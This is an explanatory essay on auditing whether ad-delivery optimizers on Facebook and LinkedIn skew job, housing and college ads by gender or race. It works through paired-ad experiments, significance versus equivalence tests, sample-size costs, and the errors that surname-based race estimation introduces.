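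Anyone who can deliver pizza can probably deliver groceries, so if the two driver ads reach different shares of women, the optimizer must be using something other than ability to do the job. Imana and colleagues say three sets of people have to match for both ads: the people targeted, the qualified people among them, and the qualified people who are online. Targeting the same audience matches the first set, choosing jobs with similar requirements matches the second, and running the ads at the same time matches the third.

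The researchers ran the ads in February 2021, with gender-neutral text and pictures of logos or offices, and linked them to real vacancies. They spent up to $50 on each ad and chose an objective that favors people likely to apply. They showed each of the three pairs to three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn, making nine trials per platform.

On Facebook, all nine trials showed a significant difference in the expected direction. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine was significant, and only barely. The researchers describe the direction of that result inconsistently. The contrast between the platforms makes it harder to argue that the skew simply reflects differences in how men and women respond to these jobs that any platform would reproduce.

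The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than the Facebook result is of skew. Facebook reported gender directly, but LinkedIn reported only counties, from which the researchers inferred gender. LinkedIn also withheld the county for 31% to 44% of the impressions in the trials they list. The sales ads on LinkedIn got only 349 to 521 impressions each, so a modest skew could have gone unnoticed.

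Facebook could still have attributed the skew to the advertiser, who had asked for likely applicants. Imana and colleagues therefore ran the Facebook pairs again with an objective that only maximizes the number of people reached. The gaps became smaller, but seven of the nine trials still showed a significant difference. The advertiser's choice of objective may have added to the skew, but it didn't account for all of it.

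### Pairing colleges after Meta's repair

The most recent of the three experiments took place after Meta launched VRS, but it tested education ads, which VRS didn't cover. Between April 2023 and April 2024, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ran paired ads, one for a for-profit college and one for a public college (*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, 2024). Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges in the US and 14% at public colleges. Some researchers have linked for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults, so the possible harm here was that Black users would see too many of those colleges' ads.

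All the colleges in the main experiment offered online degrees and admitted about half of their applicants or more. One pair matched Strayer University, a for-profit college where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. The ads had the same headline apart from the college's name, and showed a logo or campus but no faces. The researchers ran three pairs on two audiences each. In all six trials, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users, and in five the difference was significant.

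They then repeated the test with ads the colleges had used, which showed students' faces. The gap grew in every pair. For Strayer and Colorado State, it rose from 7 percentage points to 11 in one comparison. A further experiment tested ads for colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the Colorado State ad that ran beside it.

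These pairs are less closely matched than the driver jobs. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that users may know one college's brand better or have friends and relatives who went there. Choosing non-elite colleges and an audience in North Carolina, far from most of the campuses, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some people may also have seen both ads, which would slightly violate the significance test's assumption of independent samples. Still, the results are good evidence that Meta's optimizer was sorting people by race, or by something closely related to it, more than a year after the settlement.

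### Could the skew reflect what people want?

Facebook told Global Witness in 2021 that it tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. Sometimes that seems harmless. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. They accept that this could be the relevance system working as intended. Corpus and Koenecke point out that if groups engage with an ad at different rates, forcing equal delivery will reduce clicks even when the platform's predictions are perfectly accurate.

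The equal-qualification design answers only part of this objection. It shows that Facebook's optimizer was not just finding qualified drivers, but people equally qualified for two jobs may still prefer one. Perhaps more women would rather deliver groceries during the day than pizza at night. The transparent images show that the optimizer acts on a prediction before an ad's viewers have reacted, but a prediction learned from earlier ads might be correct. An outsider can't easily check, because people who never see an ad can't click on it.

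But an accurate prediction is only a partial defense. The auction can magnify a small difference in click rates, as it did for the landlord. A difference between group averages is also a poor guide to any one person's interests. A woman who would gladly work at a lumber yard may never learn that the job exists, and the employer who wanted to reach her won't know that she missed the ad. Past advertising can also shape the interest that a model detects. For-profit colleges have a history of targeting racial minorities, so a model trained on the resulting clicks and enrollments could continue that targeting for a college that had stopped it.

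Whether a real difference in interest justifies skew is a moral and legal question, and running more ads won't settle it. A person checking Meta's repair doesn't have to settle it either, because VRS is supposed to narrow the gap whether it comes from prejudice in the data or genuine preference.

### Choosing pairs to check a repair

A pair of ads can show that a repair worked only if its delivery was skewed before the repair. If LinkedIn announced that it had removed gender bias from its job ads, rerunning the Domino's and Instacart ads there and finding no difference would be almost no evidence of a repair, since there was hardly any difference in 2021.

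It's easy to end up with uninformative test ads by accident. When Imana and colleagues evaluated VRS, they deliberately chose ads that they expected to skew, such as one for golf and one for a hair product. Yet in 15 of their 18 comparisons by gender, the gap between the actual and eligible audiences was already below 5% with VRS off. Only the comparisons by race left VRS much to correct. (These comparisons used two copies of the same ad on separate audiences, to stop the copies competing with each other, and so gave up the control for competition that an ordinary pair provides.)

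The earlier skew also has to be recent. The Domino's and Instacart ads differed on Facebook in February 2021, almost two years before VRS began. If they no longer differ, VRS might be the reason, but so might a new click model or a change in who works for the two companies. Auditors could guard against this by running another pair at the same time in a category that the repair doesn't cover, such as education, which it didn't cover in 2023. If the college ads still skewed and the job ads no longer did, a general change to the platform would be a less likely explanation. Skew in the college ads would also confirm that the experiment could detect it.

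Even a well-chosen pair of ads supports a conclusion only about the contrast it contains. Ads for drivers at two companies test whether the optimizer links those companies with men and women, but not how it treats ads for nurses and mechanics, or the same driver ads with a photograph of a person added. Ali and colleagues' results show how much a picture can matter. A broader claim needs many pairs, preferably drawn at random from the kinds of ads it covers. Keeping tests secret from the platform is harder here, because nobody knows whether a new pair would have skewed before the repair. It would be best to measure a large set of pairs before the repair and keep most of them secret until afterwards.

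Finally, a repair can meet its target and still fail a paired test. Suppose the target allows the share of women in an ad's audience to be up to 10 percentage points above or below their share of the eligible audience. If one ad is at the upper limit and the other is at the lower, they differ by 20 points, more than twice the gap between DeVry and Colorado State. With enough impressions, an auditor would find that difference highly significant, and the platform could truthfully reply that both ads were within the limit.

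## How much data it takes to show that skew is gone

If an auditor reruns a pair of ads after a repair and the two audiences no longer differ significantly, the skew may still be there, although the platform will probably announce that outside testing found none. If the auditor bought too few impressions, the same test might have found nothing before the repair either. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample is too small to reveal one. Telling these apart takes a different test and usually more data. Except where a source is named, the sample sizes, probabilities and costs below are new calculations from standard formulas, not figures from a published audit.

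### The test that ad auditors use

Auditors usually judge the gap between two ads with a two-proportion Z-test, which compares it with the gaps that chance produces. In the version that Imana and colleagues set out, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions that the two ads received from the groups under study, and s₁ and s₂ are group A's share of each. The auditor then calculates:

D = s₂ − s₁

p = group A's share of both ads' impressions combined

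SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Z = D/SE

D is the observed gap. The pooled share, p, is the best estimate of group A's share if the optimizer treats the two ads alike. SE is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. It shrinks as the ads get more impressions, and it is largest when p is 50%. Z is the gap measured in standard errors. Without skew, Z exceeds 1.645 in only 5% of tests, so auditors call the skew statistically significant when Z passes that value. (The test is one-sided because the auditor has predicted which ad will reach more of group A.)

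Suppose group A receives 150 of the first ad's 300 impressions and 165 of the second ad's 300. The gap is 5 percentage points, the pooled share p is 52.5% and the standard error (SE) is 4.1 points, so Z is 1.23. The skew isn't significant, and the optimizer passes the audit. If each ad gets 1,500 impressions with the same shares, SE falls to 1.8 points and Z rises to 2.74, so the skew is clearly significant and the same optimizer fails.

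The Z-test assumes there is no skew, and the auditor needs strong data to reject that assumption. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against such an assumption but never for it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) still includes an algorithm that returns "Model fairness certified" whenever a test for zero disparity isn't significant. A rule like that would certify the 300-impression pair above, and the easiest way to pass it is to keep the audit small.

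### How much skew a small audit can miss

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

When group A's share is near 50% and each ad gets n impressions, p(1 − p) is about 0.25 and SE is about √(0.5/n). The observed gap has to exceed 1.645 standard errors to be significant. Since observed gaps scatter around the true one, the true gap has to be larger still, and a further 0.842 standard errors gives the auditor an 80% chance of a significant result. The smallest gap that the test detects reliably is therefore:

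(1.645 + 0.842) × √(0.5/n)

With 300 impressions per ad, this is 2.487 × 4.082, or 10.2 percentage points. With 1,500 it is 2.487 × 1.826, or 4.5 points. Rearranging the formula gives n = 3.09/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number of impressions. (A slightly longer formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives almost the same answer: 308 impressions instead of 309 for shares of 45% and 55%.)

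If the true gap is 5 points and each ad gets 300 impressions, the power is 34%, so about two audits in three would miss the skew. By the same formula, the smallest gap that the LinkedIn sales ads of 2021 could reliably reveal was roughly 8 or 9 points.

Unequal samples make skew even harder to detect. If one ad gets 2,700 impressions and the other gets 300, the pair is only as informative as two ads with 540 each. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) found similar limits in tests for whether a predictive model works better for one group than another. With 1,000 cases split evenly between two groups, the tests reached 80% power only when the groups differed by at least 0.1 in AUC, a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When the groups or the outcomes were unbalanced, power was low even with 2,000 cases.

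*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of decisions about people in different cities, in which the unfair cities were known. An audit that an outsider could carry out caught 22.4% of the unfair cities. An audit with exact knowledge of where the protected group lived caught 43.8%, so estimating group membership, as auditors of race in ad delivery also must, roughly halved the detections. The paper advises auditors to report a failure to find unfairness as weak evidence of fairness.

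### Reversing the burden with an equivalence test

An equivalence test assumes that the skew is at least as large as some margin unless the auditor has strong data showing that it is smaller. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin in advance at the smallest effect that would matter.

The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits it to the statisticians Schuirmann and Westlake. For a pair of ads and a margin δ, the skew counts as smaller than the margin if both of these hold:

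(D + δ)/SE > 1.645

(D − δ)/SE < −1.645

One condition rules out a gap of δ or more in favor of the first ad, and the other rules out a gap that large in favor of the second. Together they require the 90% confidence interval for the gap, D ± 1.645 × SE, to lie between −δ and +δ.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, built an audit procedure around this test and tried it on the prices of 34 car insurers in Illinois. They allow three verdicts. A company passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass and should lead to more data collection. Here is how five invented audits of ad pairs would turn out with a margin of 5 points:

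| Impressions per ad | Observed gap (points) | 90% interval (points) | Ordinary Z-test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | −1.7 to 11.7 | No significant skew | Insufficient information |
| 1,500 | 1 | −2.0 to 4.0 | No significant skew | Pass |
| 1,500 | 4 | 1.0 to 7.0 | Significant skew | Insufficient information |
| 1,500 | 10 | 7.0 to 13.0 | Significant skew | Fail |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Significant skew | Pass |

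A platform can pass either test and fail the other. The 300-impression audit shows no significant skew but can't rule out a gap of 11 points. With so few impressions, even an observed gap of zero would fail the equivalence test. The 10,000-impression audit shows that some skew almost certainly exists but is smaller than the margin. A platform with a small, tolerable skew can therefore benefit from equivalence testing, because it would always fail an ordinary significance test with a large enough sample.

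### What the impressions cost

An auditor planning an equivalence test has to ask how likely a repaired system is to pass. Suppose that the true gap is zero and the auditor wants an 80% chance of a pass. The observed gap can stray too far in either direction, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side, and 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the calculation:

n = 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)²/δ² = 4.28/δ²

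For a margin of 5 points, n is 4.28/0.0025, or about 1,700 impressions per ad. Impressions cost Imana and colleagues 1.3 cents each when they evaluated VRS, based on spending $20 per ad and getting about 1,500 impressions per ad on average.

| Gap or margin | Impressions per ad to detect a gap this large | Impressions per ad to show that the gap is smaller | Cost per pair of showing that it is smaller |
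|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | 430 | $11 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 1,700 | $46 |
| 2 points | 7,700 | 10,700 | $285 |
| 1 point | 30,900 | 43,000 | $1,140 |

These sums are small. Ali and colleagues spent enough on their 2019 experiments to pay for seven pairs with a margin of 1 point.

But the third column assumes that the repair was perfect. If 2 points of skew remain and the margin is 5, only 3 points separate the skew from the margin, and the number of impressions needed per ad doubles to about 3,400. If 4 points remain, it rises to about 30,900. This matters for VRS, which is likely to leave some skew behind. A platform that wants to pass with fewer impressions has a reason to bring its skew well below the margin.

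The auditor also needs a large enough audience. In Imana and colleagues' simulations, which use delivery rates similar to those of earlier real ads, an audience of 10,000 yields about 650 impressions per ad and an audience of 30,000 yields about 2,000. At that rate, a 1-point margin would take an audience of roughly 650,000. The auditor could instead spend more on a smaller audience, but then the same people would see the ad repeatedly.

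### Why a real audit needs more

The formulas treat each impression as independent evidence. A second impression shown to the same person adds much less, because the person's group is the same. Suppose 750 people see an ad once and 250 people see it three times. That makes 1,500 impressions, but for estimating group shares they count as only 750 independent ones. This number is the square of the total impressions divided by the sum of the squares of each person's count, or 1,500²/3,000. As a result, the smallest gap the auditor can reliably detect grows from 4.5 to 6.4 points.

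An auditor would know from the ad's reported reach that the average person saw it 1.5 times. The 1,500 impressions are therefore worth at most 1,000 independent observations (1,500 divided by 1.5). The more unevenly they were spread across people, the less they are worth, and the auditor can't see how uneven the spread was. Counting people instead of impressions avoids the problem.

Skew can also vary from one audience to another, and more impressions from the same audience won't average this out. When Jafta and colleagues raised the number of residents in each audit of their simulated cities from 400 to 1,600, the random variation within a city halved, but the variation between fair cities hardly changed. Its share of the total variance rose from about half to 80%.

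Suppose the gap between a pair of ads has a standard deviation of 3 points across audiences, and the auditor wants to show that the average gap is under 5 points. An 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of at most 5/2.927, or 1.71 points. With three audiences, the variation between them alone contributes 3/√3, or 1.73 points, so even unlimited impressions would not be enough. Five audiences with 1,500 impressions per ad would reduce the standard error to 1.57 points and cost about $200. In practice the auditor would want a few more audiences, because five give only a rough estimate of how much audiences vary. Pooling all the impressions from three audiences into one Z-test would give a standard error of 1.05 points, about half the true value.

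Testing many pairs of ads also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 pairs on a system with no skew and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. To keep 80% power for a 5-point gap across 20 pairs, the auditor would then need about 2,700 impressions per ad instead of 1,240. Some newer methods use data more efficiently. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) repeatedly resamples the data to test many overlapping groups at once. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) combines its test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

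In an equivalence test, the same problem works against the platform. If the claim is that all 20 pairs are within the margin, every pair has to pass. With 1,700 impressions per ad, each pair has an 80% chance of passing even if its true gap is zero, so the chance that all 20 pass is about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,500 impressions per ad. But if the platform may run 20 audits and publish whichever one it likes, a system whose skew sits exactly at the margin has a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. Auditors therefore have to list all the tests beforehand and report all the results. (Repeating an audit month after month adds further chances for error.)

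Combining all the data into one large test can hide skew. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, found that women made up 51.5% of the people who registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it found five disparities when it looked at stages and types of job separately. For example, the ratio between men's and women's chances of making the shortlist was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. Pooling ads for mechanics with ads for preschool teachers could hide skew in the same way.

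Splitting the data into finer groups leaves fewer observations in each. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) addresses this by replacing fixed thresholds with tests that adjust to the size of the group, including a Bayesian test for very small ones. Such a test shows how uncertain a result is but can't reduce that uncertainty, so the result for a group with 40 impressions will still be "insufficient information".

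### From test ads to all ads

Even a precise result for a set of test ads applies only to those ads. With VRS on, all 18 of the comparisons by race that Imana and colleagues ran came in under the 10% limit, but that alone doesn't show how often housing ads in general would.

If a share q of all ads is under the limit, the chance that 18 randomly chosen ads are all under it is q¹⁸, which equals 5% when q is 0.847. An auditor who found all 18 under the limit could therefore say with 95% confidence that at least about 85% of all ads were under it. This would be useful because the settlement required 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions to meet the 10% limit for estimated race.

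But the calculation doesn't apply to these ads. It requires 18 independent draws, and Imana and colleagues ran six ads on three audiences each. If the three runs of an ad tend to pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to six passes out of six, which gives a lower bound of only 61%. More importantly, the ads must be a random sample of the ads that the claim covers. The researchers picked these ads themselves, several of them for their expected skew, and declared them as housing ads only to switch VRS on, so the results can't be turned into a percentage of all housing ads. Real housing ads may be easier for VRS to correct, or some may be harder, such as those with unusual targeting or very large budgets.

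To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of housing ads are under a limit, an auditor would need only 59 random ads with no failures. Even if 98% of housing ads were under the limit, the chance that all 59 would pass is only 30%. A larger sample could allow for a few failures. The obstacle for outsiders is that only Meta has a full list of housing ads and the estimated race of the people who saw them.

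### How to choose the margin

These sample sizes all depend on the margin, which can't be derived from statistics alone. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that researchers on lower back pain use 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter pain scale as the smallest difference that matters, because that is when patients say they feel slightly better. There's no comparable study of how much skew in ad delivery it takes before people start to miss out on homes.

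Another option is to borrow a number from existing rules. Huang and Hooker took two from insurance and employment regulation: a price gap of 5%, and a ratio of 0.80 between groups. They acknowledge that the margins still need a basis in the actual cost to consumers. Their results also show that the choice of margin can determine whether an insurer passes. After adjusting for risk, the insurer Garrison charged about 9% more in ZIP codes where most residents were not white. Garrison would have passed under the ratio rule alone, which allows prices up to 25% higher. It failed, as did all the other insurers, because Huang and Hooker also applied the 5% rule.

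Converting the ratio rule to percentage points shows how strict a given margin is for ads. If two groups are equally large and one sees an ad at 80% of the other's rate, that group makes up 0.8/1.8, or 44.4%, of the audience, which is 5.6 points below an even share. A 5-point margin is therefore slightly stricter than the ratio rule. A 10-point margin would let an ad reach one group at only two thirds of the other's rate.

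The margin has to be smaller than the original skew. With a 10-point margin, the 8-point gap between the DeVry and Colorado State ads would count as "stopped" before any repair.

A very small margin has drawbacks too. It makes the test more expensive, although $1,140 is not much for a regulator. A better reason to avoid one is that even a fair system doesn't score exactly zero. If an ad goes to a perfectly even audience and gets 300 impressions, the minimum for the settlement's targets, chance alone will push it more than 5 points off balance about 8% of the time. An auditor can measure this noise by running two identical copies of an ad as a pair and comparing their audiences. If identical ads regularly differ by 2 points for reasons that the formulas leave out, a 1-point margin would penalize the platform for something other than skew.

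The same number may also not suit every population. In Jafta and colleagues' simulations, a threshold that worked for one set of fair cities wrongly flagged up to 21% of fair cities with different geography. They recommend standardizing the procedure and recalculating the threshold for each place. Group size creates a simpler version of this problem for ads. A 5-point drop in share removes a tenth of a group's impressions if the group makes up half of the eligible audience, but half of them if it makes up a tenth. For small groups, a margin stated as a ratio would be fairer.

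### Who should have to prove it

The choice between an ordinary test and an equivalence test also determines who loses when there is little evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares a test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, the company has no incentive to hand over data, because the data can only hurt its case. If the auditor instead presumes noncompliance, the company has to produce enough evidence to change the auditor's mind.

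New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its rules require enough historical data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify what auditors should assume at the start of the test. If they assume compliance and the tool is fair, they can't reach a significant result, however much data the employer provides. *Applied and Filtered* reports an earlier finding that only 5% of 391 employers covered by the law had posted an audit, and that 96% of the posted audits showed ratios above 0.80. Employers may have published mainly favorable results.

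When a platform claims to have fixed something, there is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on the platform. It controls the system and already holds the data, and 43,000 impressions is a trivial number for Meta. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that outside auditors typically have less money than the developer and little access to the system, and may lack technical expertise.

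Tang and colleagues point out that wrongly declaring a violation can impose substantial costs on regulators and companies. They suggest a strict test for formally certifying a violation and a more sensitive one for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm. Under an equivalence test, a small platform with few housing ads might never collect enough data to prove itself fair, and an auditor acting in bad faith could keep a platform from being cleared by running only tiny audits. Huang and Hooker's third verdict, "insufficient information," limits the damage as long as nobody reports it as a failure.

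These arguments apply at different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone who accuses a platform of skew for the first time should have to show it, and an ordinary significance test suits that. Once skew has been shown and the platform asks for oversight to end, presuming fairness is much harder to defend, and the equivalence test fits better. The Dutch equality body followed a similar order in its 2025 decision on Meta's job ads, where the complainants' tests shifted the burden of proof to Meta.

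The party with the burden of proof doesn't have to run the test. A settlement could make the platform pay for impressions that an independent auditor chooses and buys. Testing a hundred pairs of ads with a 1-point margin would cost about $114,000, almost exactly the penalty Meta paid in 2022. That estimate doesn't allow for repeated impressions or differences between audiences.

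## Measuring race when the platform does not report it

Meta reports the age, gender and region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so someone checking whether housing ads now reach Black users has to infer race. Auditors either build an audience in which a user's region indicates their race or estimate race from surnames and addresses.

### Making region reveal race

The regions in Meta's reports are media markets, such as Raleigh-Durham or Charlotte. For their test of college ads, Imana and colleagues combined these reports with North Carolina's voter records, in which voters state their race:

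1. They divided the state's media markets into two groups, one including Raleigh-Durham and Wilmington and the other including Charlotte and Greensboro.
2. They picked 15,000 Black voters from the Raleigh group and 15,000 white voters from the Charlotte group, and uploaded their details for Meta to match with accounts.
3. They showed both ads in a pair to this audience. They counted people reached in the Raleigh group as Black and people reached in the Charlotte group as white, and ignored anyone reached elsewhere.
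4. They repeated the test on a swapped audience, with white voters from the Raleigh group and Black voters from the Charlotte group.

The swap, which Ali and colleagues also used for their housing ads, separates regional differences from racial ones. Suppose one college is better known around Raleigh, so its ad does better there. The extra viewers count as Black in the first audience and as white in the swapped one. If the gap between the two ads is 7 percentage points in the first test and 3 in the second, and we assume the two effects add up, then race accounts for the average of 5 points, while region adds 2 points in the first test and subtracts 2 in the second.

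The two versions don't always agree. For American InterContinental University and Fort Hays State University, the gap was significant in the original audience but not in the swapped one. Imana and colleagues suggest that these schools' student bodies differ less by race. That could explain a small gap but not the disagreement between the two tests, which could be due to region or chance. Results also varied more when the researchers used Florida and North Carolina as the two regions, perhaps because people use the platform differently in each state.

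Equal uploads don't guarantee an equal audience either. When Imana and colleagues uploaded balanced lists to evaluate VRS, only about 43% of the people whom Meta matched with accounts were Black. An ad whose viewers were 43% Black would have matched the racial makeup of its audience. This is another reason to compare two ads with each other instead of comparing one with an even split.

The method's main strength is that the race on the voter list is the voter's own answer. But few states collect it. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) lists six: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. People who aren't registered to vote are missing from the list. A more basic limit for anyone checking a repair is that the method works only for audiences the auditor has built. A real landlord's ad reaches people of every race in each market, so its regional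 breakdown reveals little about race.

### Estimating race from a surname and a place

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) can estimate race anywhere in the US. It grew out of research on health care, and regulators have used it to look for discrimination by lenders, who generally can't ask applicants for their race. Meta uses it to measure race in VRS. BISG starts with the racial makeup of people with a given surname and updates it with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

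P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

P(place | race) is the share of a racial group's whole population that lives in that place. Here is a worked example for someone named Hallam, with invented figures and only two groups:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People named Hallam | 30% | 70% |
| Share of the group's population living in this ZIP code | 0.04% | 0.01% |
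| Product | 0.012% | 0.007% |
| Estimated probability | 63% | 37% |

The surname alone suggests that this person is probably white, but the surname and address together suggest that they are probably Black. If a Hallam lived instead in a ZIP code that is home to 0.01% of Black people and 0.02% of white people, the probability that they are Black would be only 18%.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This isn't quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) calls the assumption "quite strong and often implausible in practice".

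Even a perfectly accurate probability leads to errors once an auditor turns it into a label. Meta assigns a race when the probability passes 50%. That rule labels every Hallam in the first ZIP code as Black, although 37% of them are white. A 70% threshold would leave them all unlabeled.

Imana and colleagues tested how often such labels are wrong by applying BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose stated race they knew. At the 50% threshold, 47% of the people labeled Black were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labeled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups. The error is larger for the Black label partly because white voters outnumber Black voters by more than three to one in the files, so mislabeling even a modest share of white voters puts many of them among those labeled Black. Raising the threshold to 70% cut the white share of those labeled Black to 38%.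 An auditor who used the 50% labels to build an audience of 30,000 split evenly between Black and white people would actually get one that was about one third Black and two thirds white.

### Why wrong labels shrink the gap

Imana and colleagues had expected such errors to exaggerate skew in some cases and hide it in others. Instead, they proved two results about paired ads. If the optimizer has no skew, the errors do no harm, because both ads go to the same mislabeled audience and the expected gap is still zero. If the optimizer does have skew, the measured gap is always smaller than the true one. The proof relies on several assumptions:

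- The audience contains equal numbers of people labeled Black and labeled white, and the error rates are exactly those found in data with known race.
- Without skew, everyone has the same chance of seeing each ad.
- One ad is neutral. The other reaches one group less often than normal and the other group more often by the same proportion. People of other races count with the favored group.
- The optimizer responds to people's true race, and its skew is unrelated to the labeling errors.

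The last assumption matters most. Imana and colleagues defend it by arguing that Meta's delivery system uses detailed behavioral data, which probably track true race more closely than BISG does. They leave to future research the case where skew and labeling errors are related.

The amount of shrinkage follows from these assumptions. The approximation below is a new calculation based on expressions in their proof. Let p be the share of people labeled Black who are not Black, and q the share of people labeled white who are Black. Suppose the skewed ad reaches Black users at (1 − e) times the normal rate and everyone else at (1 + e) times the normal rate. The rates for the labeled groups are then:

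Labeled Black: (1 − p)(1 − e) + p(1 + e) = 1 − e(1 − 2p)

Labeled white: q(1 − e) + (1 − q)(1 + e) = 1 + e(1 − 2q)

The difference between these rates is 2e(1 − p − q). With perfect labels it would be 2e. For small amounts of skew, therefore:

measured gap ≈ (1 − p − q) × true gap

With error rates of 0.47 and 0.14, the measured gap is about 39% of the true one. The exact formula also divides by 1 + e(p − q), so the ratio falls slightly as the skew grows. Counting people of other races as errors raises p to 0.50 and lowers the ratio from about 39% to about 35%. If the labels were random, both labeled groups would contain the same mix of people, and the measured gap would be zero however biased the optimizer was.

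Detecting a gap 39% as large with the same power takes about seven times as many impressions (1/0.39²). With 1,500 impressions per ad, an auditor would have an 86% chance of detecting a 5-point gap if they knew everyone's race, but about a 28% chance with these BISG labels.

### How much skew the simulations missed

Imana and colleagues simulated ads that reached 6.5% of their audience and looked for cases in which an auditor would find significant skew with true race but not with BISG. They describe skew with a multiplier, in which 1 means none and 0.87 means that the first ad reaches Black users at 87% of the normal rate. With an audience of 10,000 and a threshold of 50%, BISG missed skew with multipliers from about 0.73 to 0.91. At a threshold of 70%, the range narrowed to between 0.81 and 0.91. Subtracting the multiplier from 1 and halving the result gives the true gap between the two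 ads:

| Audience | Gaps missed at 50% threshold | Gaps missed at 70% threshold | Gaps missed at 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 to 13.5 points | 4.5 to 9.5 points | 4.5 to 6.5 points |
| 30,000 | 2.5 to 7.5 points | 2.5 to 5 points | 2.5 to 4 points |
| 150,000 | 0.5 to 3 points | 0.5 to 2 points | 0.5 to 1.5 points |

At either of the two lower thresholds, an audit with an audience of 10,000 would miss a gap as large as the 8 points between the DeVry and Colorado State ads. A stricter threshold helps, but it excludes everyone whose name and address leave their race unclear. The auditor then needs more names to build an audience of the same size, and the remaining people may not be typical of their racial group.

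The researchers also proposed a correction for labeling errors. Meta reports how many people in each labeled group saw an ad. From those two counts and the known error rates, the auditor can solve two equations for the ad's overall delivery rate and its skew. The auditor then uses these values to calculate the expected number of truly Black and truly white people who saw the ad, and repeats the significance test with those numbers.

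In the worked example, the skewed ad reached 976 people labeled Black and 1,065 labeled white. The correction changes these counts to 544 Black and 1,429 white people. The gap between the two ads rises from about 2.2 percentage points to 5.5 and becomes statistically significant, with the test statistic Z increasing from 1.39 to 3.73.

The correction estimates the size of the skew well, but the increase in significance is misleading. Scaling up a small measured gap also scales up its random error. In the example, a gap of 2.2 points with a standard error of 1.6 becomes a gap of 5.5 points with a standard error of about 4, so Z should hardly change. The corrected test instead uses the estimated counts as if Meta had reported them, which gives a standard error of 1.5. In a new calculation for this example, a system with no skew would fail the corrected test about 27% of the time instead of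 5%. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method models the expected error but not its variance. An auditor who uses the correction still needs roughly seven times the data.

### Why the error favors a finding of "fixed"

Under these assumptions, mislabeling will cause an auditor to overlook some real skew, but it can't create a gap where there was none. A significant gap from the ordinary test is therefore still good evidence for an accusation. But when a platform claims to have fixed its system, the same errors make that claim too easy to support.

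An equivalence test doesn't solve this problem if the auditor ignores the errors. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the true gap is 10, so the system should fail. BISG would shrink the measured gap to about 3.7 points. With 1,700 impressions per ad, the system would wrongly pass about 19% of the time. With 100,000, it would almost always pass, because the larger sample would make the auditor very confident that the measured gap was below 5 points.

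The auditor could shrink the margin by the same factor as the gap, from 5 points to about 1.95. A system with no skew would then need about 11,300 impressions per ad to have an 80% chance of passing, at a cost of about $300 per pair, compared with 1,700 impressions and $46 if everyone's race were known. The extra cost is a minor obstacle, but finding the right factor is harder because error rates depend on the population, and most states have no voter records with which to measure them. If the real factor were 25% instead of 39%, a measured limit of 1.95 points would allow a true gap of almost 8 points.

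### When proxies exaggerate the gap

If the optimizer responds to where people live rather than their race, mislabeling can instead exaggerate the gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighborhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor neighborhood has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by their neighborhood's majority finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points, because the auditor counts the disadvantaged people who got loans as advantaged and the advantaged people who were denied as disadvantaged.

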